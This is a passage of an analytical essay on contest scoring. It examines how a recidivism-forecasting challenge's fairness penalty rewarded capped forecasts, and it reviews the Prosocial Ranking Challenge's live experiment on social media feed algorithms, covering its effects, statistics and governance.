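When a webinar participant raised the problem of police bias, Hunt replied that the training and test data should contain the same bias, so entrants could account for it. But the scoring gave entrants a reason to reproduce that bias. A team that lowered its forecasts for people in heavily policed groups would have moved those forecasts further from the recorded arrests and worsened its Brier score.

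The data also had a flaw similar to the leaks in the RecSys Challenge 2024. Porter and Mohler found that people with missing employment figures never had a new arrest, so they set the forecasts to zero for all 274 such people in the test data. Jegede and colleagues report that a team from the software company SAS Institute found leaks in the employment and drug-test data and advised against relying on any of the contest's models. SAS had won the fairness prize for men in the third round.

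### What a better formula would need

Circo and Wheeler propose adding the penalty instead of multiplying:

score = Brier score + λ × gap,

where lower is better and λ sets the importance of fairness. They suggest 0.1, which would make the result less sensitive to a few mistaken flags. But capping would still pay. In the earlier example, it would save 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003 and cost 0.0006. Honest forecasts would win only with λ below about 0.02, and the gap would then hardly affect the score.

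Basing the penalty on false negatives, people with a new arrest whom the forecasts did not flag, would not solve the problem either. Porter and Mohler say they would not have capped their forecasts under a penalty that used false negative rates. But a model that flags nobody has a false negative rate of 100 percent in both groups, so the gap is again zero.

The formula therefore needs to penalize flagging nobody. Circo and Wheeler offer two ways to tie the cutoff to real decisions, and both can do this. If a department has room for 100 people in intensive supervision, the organizers could flag the 100 people with the highest forecasts. An entrant could then no longer avoid false positives by lowering all the high forecasts together.

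The other way is to weigh the harm from the two kinds of error. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed arrest as 3. For a person with risk p, the expected harm is 3p without a flag and 1 − p with one, so the department should flag anyone with a risk above 0.25. A cutoff of 0.5 would be right only if both errors were equally harmful. If 300 people out of 1,000 have a new arrest, flagging nobody gives a total harm of 3 × 300 = 900. A model that flags 400 people, including 200 of the 300, makes 200 false alarms and misses 100 arrests, for a total of 500.

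Circo and Wheeler acknowledge that these costs are difficult to estimate, so they also suggest averaging the results over several cutoffs. This would increase the loss from capping, because an entrant would have to keep every prediction below the lowest cutoff to avoid all false positives. Capping might still be worthwhile, since the loss from capping at 0.3 was only about 0.01 in Mohler and Porter's comparison.

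A better formula should also check calibration, meaning that about 30 percent of people with a forecast of 0.3 are arrested again, and likewise for other forecasts. A calibration check could detect the capping in the example, because 60 percent of the people whose forecasts the entrant lowered to 0.49 would be arrested again. Checking each racial group separately would also reveal whether a team had lowered only Black people's forecasts, a method Mohler and Porter object to because it changes the scores of only some individuals.

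A forecast that gives everyone in a group that group's average rate is perfectly calibrated by group but useless for deciding which members to supervise. A challenge that scored calibration would therefore also need the Brier score, or a measure of the harm from wrong decisions, to reward forecasts that distinguish between people.

### Fairness definitions that cannot all hold

White, Rief and colleagues note that scholars recognize up to six definitions of fairness. Some of these definitions conflict when groups have different base rates. In the following invented example, flagged people are equally likely to have a new arrest in both groups, and the model misses the same share of arrests in each.

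| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 200 |
| People flagged | 333 | 167 |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 200 (60%) | 100 (60%) |
| Missed arrests | 200 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| False positives | 133 | 67 |
| False positive rate | 22% | 8% |

The false positive rates differ because group A has more arrests to find and fewer people without one. In general,

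false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m),

where r is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest, and m is the share of arrests the model misses. If v and m are the same in both groups but r is not, the false positive rates must differ. There are two exceptions. One is a model whose flags are always right, so that v is 1. The other is a model that misses every arrest, so that m is 1, and a model that flags nobody does exactly that.

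An organizer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. But the conflict was mild for men in the Georgia data. In the test set, 32.2 percent of Black men and 29.7 percent of white men were arrested again in the first year. With the same v and m as in the example, their false positive rates would be 15.8 and 14.1 percent. A scoring formula could have allowed for that difference without rewarding entries that flagged nobody.

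### Whether capped forecasts are still useful

Capped forecasts still rank most people by risk. Someone with a forecast of 0.4 remains above someone with 0.2, and only the people at the cap are tied. If the cap affected only 5 percent of parolees, a department could still use the capped forecasts to give extra help to the riskiest fifth, because everyone at the cap would be in that group. It could also ask the team for the uncapped forecasts.

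Mohler and Porter nevertheless consider capped forecasts useless in practice, because a department needs forecasts above its cutoff to identify people for support or supervision. That is true for a department that flags people at 0.5, but a department with a lower cutoff would lose little.

But lowering the cutoff brings back the racial gap. Capping a linear regression model's forecasts just below 0.5 gives it a false positive rate of zero for both Black and white people under the contest's rules. If a department then flagged everyone with a forecast of 0.3 or more, the cap would make no difference. Among people with no new arrest, the model would wrongly flag 48.5 percent of those who were Black and 35.4 percent of those who were white.

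## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: judging by effects on people

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which opened in January 2024, tested its entries on people. Teams proposed new ways to choose and order the posts in social media feeds, and a panel of researchers picked the most promising. The organizers then altered the feeds of thousands of volunteers around the 2024 US presidential election and surveyed them about politics and their well-being. Critics of the RecSys Challenge 2024 had asked for similar live tests. The recidivism contest compared forecasts with arrest records, but nobody tested how a department's use of the forecasts would affect people on parole.

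"Prosocial" is a term from psychology for behavior meant to benefit others. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, led the project.

### A contest without a leaderboard

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) announced $60,000 in prizes. Each team submitted a prototype and explained which outcome it would change and why that would be desirable. The judges, mostly political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists, looked for a plausible theory, an effect large enough to detect and a change that seemed like a good idea. Finalists received $1,000 each and a month to make their code fast and stable, and those who managed it shared another $50,000. As their reward, the winning teams had their algorithms tested in an experiment and received co-authorship of the resulting paper. No prize money depended on the experiment's results.

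The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 21 entries, and the judges chose eight finalists.

| Team leader | What the algorithm does | Name in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Haroon | Adds posts from credible, politically varied news outlets, matched to the user's interests | Add News |
| Saveski | Replaces political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties | Diverse Approval |
| Srinivasan | Shows posts that users probably disagree with from sources they usually agree with, and the reverse | Challenging Stereotypes |
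| Lasser | Favors informative and friendly posts, and discourages scrolling when these run out | Not tested |
| McLoughlin | Moves down posts with moral outrage, negative sentiment or links to poor news sites | Not tested |
| Moehring | Moves down posts that link to news sites with low credibility | Not tested |
| Schmitz | Mixes political viewpoints, using language models that play people with different politics | Not tested |
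| Truong | Moves down posts likely to attract toxic replies and favors ones that please a politically varied audience | Not tested |

The organizers tested the first three and added two algorithms of their own, partly with money from Google's Jigsaw unit. Both use Jigsaw's Perspective software, which rates text for qualities such as respect and toxicity. "Uprank Bridging" sorts posts and comments by their average rating for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracts points for insults, threats, moral outrage and similar qualities.

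The contest entries changed the feed's content as well as its order. For Diverse Approval, a language model estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how valuable and interesting an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. The lower of the two scores counted, and it had to be at least 3. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a user's posts with politically surprising ones, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Add News drew on 95 outlets, a quarter of them weighted to the left, a quarter to the right and half to the center, and supplied up to 15 percent of a user's daily posts.

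### How the test worked

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, the extension intercepted the first few dozen posts, sent their text to the organizers' server and displayed the altered list it received. The control group's posts also went through the server, with the same half-second delay, but came back unchanged. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that such experiments don't need the platforms' cooperation.

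*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) reports results for 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. The control group had about 2,700 members, and each algorithm's group had between 1,300 and 1,450. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election and in the week before the inauguration. The analysis compares how much each group changed.

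In a public registry, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, listed ten primary outcomes before the tests began. Registration of this kind makes it harder for researchers to pick out whichever result looks best afterwards. The ten were:

- mental health
- support for political violence
- beliefs about the other party's support for violence
- affective polarization, or how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other
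- empathy with the other party
- political knowledge
- meaningful connections on the platforms
- good and bad experiences there
- negative emotions
- time and activity on social media

The organizers measured every algorithm on every outcome, including those it was not designed to change. Each team got one test and saw no results until the end, so it could not submit many versions and keep the one with the best score.

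But the entries were less fixed than a file of predictions. The Diverse Approval team changed its sources and settings several times during the election season. Until October 21, a bug also kept its algorithm from working for people who reached X through its old address, twitter.com. Challenging Stereotypes served stale posts for two weeks in January, overlapping with the final survey.

### Less polarization and a worse experience

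The table gives the average effect of all five algorithms in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in the control group differ from one another. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Experience on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
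| Social trust (a secondary outcome) | +0.062 | +0.005 to +0.119 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to +0.067 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to +0.034 |
| Support for political violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to +0.055 |
| Beliefs about the other side's support for violence | +0.018 | −0.035 to +0.071 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to +0.066 |

Polarization fell slightly, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, participants had rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other, and the algorithms narrowed that gap by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-run growth of 0.6 points a year, which would mean the algorithms reversed two and a half years of growth. That comparison is uncertain because the interval for the thermometer result runs from a fall of 3.0 points to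 a rise of 0.1. Only the full polarization index, which also includes how comfortable people are with having friends in each party, shows a statistically significant change at the usual 5 percent level.

Testing many outcomes also makes it more likely that one will move by chance. The organizers planned to correct for this in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's 2024 post *Dependent Variables*, but the published significance levels appear to be uncorrected. With ten outcomes, a strict correction requires a p-value below 0.005. The fall in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would fail. The worse experience, which the organizers did not want, has a p-value of about 0.002 and would pass, making it the best-supported survey result by this standard.

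The separate results show why this experiment could not have produced a leaderboard. Standard errors are in parentheses, and a negative number for polarization is an improvement.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Experience | News knowledge | Minutes per day on Facebook | On X | On Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 (0.017) | −0.068 (0.018) | −0.089 (0.066) | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
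| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (0.017) | −0.016 (0.019) | −0.028 (0.066) | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | −0.064 (0.017) | −0.019 (0.066) | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (0.019) | −0.025 (0.019) | +0.041 (0.067) | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.010 (0.018) | −0.019 (0.067) | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |

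Add News was designed to improve knowledge. It would have come last in a contest scored on knowledge and first in one scored on polarization, though the differences between algorithms on either outcome are small enough to be due to chance. The organizers say they cannot distinguish the algorithms' effects on polarization.

### Time on the platforms

In their subtitle, Stray and colleagues promise less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". They report that the algorithms reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X, which participants used on their computers for about three minutes a day. They don't know why X differed. The total across the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes, with a standard error of 0.11. In *Another algorithm is possible*, the psychologist Tom Stafford objects that time fell on two of the three platforms, though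 he considers the benefits modest but real.

These averages seem to describe only two of the five algorithms. They match the paper's separate figures for the two Perspective-based algorithms to within 0.001 minutes, even though Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute. The statistical method probably explains this. It compares people on the same date who joined at the same time and are the same number of days into the test, and it counts the control group's days from September, when the Perspective algorithms started. The contest entries started in October, so very few of their users had a matching control participant. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a gain of 0.13 minutes on X and a loss of 0.12 minutes overall.

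An earlier experiment found a clearer conflict. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, forthcoming in the American Economic Review, reports that hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced both the time people spent there and the advertising they saw. Stalinski, who worked on that paper, also helped run the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Moving or replacing posts may reduce usage and advertising less than hiding them does, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

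The organizers recorded 196 million items participants saw and 1.2 million posts and comments they wrote, but had not yet analyzed the text when they published the first results. It is therefore unknown whether people who felt less hostile also wrote less hostile posts. They also had not published the effects on people who had seen a lot of toxic or political content.

### What it costs to detect a small effect

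The organizers expected to spend about $50,000 per algorithm to recruit and pay participants. Recruitment cost more than $400,000 in total, over 80 percent of which went to finding people rather than paying them for surveys. More than 250,000 people started the screening questions, about 17,000 installed the extension, and 3,739 answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues say they practically used up the capacity of the US market-research industry for a few weeks. People left the study at similar rates in every group, which limits the bias from these losses. But the sample leaned left and included only people who did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a computer.

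They had sized the groups to detect effects of 0.1 standard deviations, but the average effect on polarization was about a quarter of that. Based on the published standard errors, an experiment would need roughly three times as many people per group to have a good chance of confirming a difference like the one between Add News and Diverse Approval. The actual experiment was large enough to test whether a family of algorithms helps on average, but too small to show which entry is best.

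The organizers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge defend its small effect in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that a ten-day experiment on X narrowed the thermometer gap by a similar 2.1 points. One-time remedies, such as a conversation or a quiz, narrow it by an average of 5.4 points, but their effect wears off, whereas a platform could run a new algorithm indefinitely. The organizers also expect a larger effect if a platform changed its phone app as well, since people do most of their scrolling there.

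Stray and colleagues go too far in calling the effects "permanent". Nobody surveyed participants after the extension was gone, and the contest entries had been running for only about three months at the last survey. The researchers argue that users generally adjust to a new algorithm within about that time, so the novelty should have worn off.

An experiment on scattered individuals also can't measure how a new algorithm would change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking systems which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. The organizers expect this effect to help, because it would give politicians and journalists a reason to be more constructive. It could also make the algorithms less effective. No publisher had a reason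 to write for a system that reached fewer than 10,000 people, but many would learn what it rewards if a whole platform used it. Diverse Approval's designers had not systematically checked their language model's ratings, and the organizers dropped a Perspective rating for nuance because it mostly responded to the length of a comment, which publishers could have exploited by writing more.

### Who decides what counts as better

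Survey answers are proxies too, and some can improve for bad reasons. If a person rates their own party 70 and the other 30, the gap is 40 points, and a feed could close it by making them despise both parties equally. In the experiment, people cooled toward their own party about as much as they warmed to the other, though neither change was statistically significant by itself. Measuring trust and well-being too gives some protection, because a feed that spread general contempt would probably lower them.

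In the knowledge test, participants judged whether each of five recent headlines was true. Add News chose stories by each user's interests, so people could have learned a good deal without recognizing those five. The average also doesn't show that knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats and rose slightly among Democrats, though the rise could easily be chance. The decline is one of 24 subgroup results and may also be chance, but a societal benchmark would need a rule for scoring results when some people gain and others lose. Budak (2026), one of the organizers, lists constructing the outcomes and relying on toxicity scores among the project's difficulties in the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

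A deeper objection is that less polarization may not be an improvement. Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that groups seeking equality often cause polarization because they threaten the status of dominant groups. Their main example is Black Lives Matter, which advanced police reform and provoked an intense backlash. A feed that hid such a movement could score better on feelings between the parties than one that showed it. Kreiss and McGregor want platforms to be "solving for democracy, not polarization".

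Stray and colleagues answer that they want to make conflict less destructive, not eliminate it, and that they measured empathy and support for violence for this reason. But neither changed. The improvement was in warmth between the parties, the measure the objection applies to most directly.

The organizers chose the outcomes in consultation with their scientific advisers, who were also the judges, and limited the list to what people would tolerate in a survey. Teams could propose up to three questions of their own. The people whose feeds changed had no say in choosing the outcomes. Magdalena Wojcieszak of UC Davis was both a judge and a member of the Add News team, and organizers, judges and winning teams wrote the results paper together. The rules called for anonymous entries and barred judges from assessing any entry in which they had a conflict of interest. Public registration of the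 outcomes offers some further protection, but the contest had no neutral scoring agency like the one DARPA's evaluations relied on.

The organizers also did not specify how to weigh one outcome against another, so the results do not show whether Add News, which reduced polarization but made people's experience worse, was an improvement. Stray and colleagues recommend watching for such side effects.

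One alternative is to let users decide. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organizers say they left out user controls because most people would not use them, which makes good default settings important. Stray has since worked on MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that favors constructive posts and lets people adjust the ranking. It had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). These users chose the goal themselves, but people who seek out a constructive feed may not be the ones most hostile to the other party.
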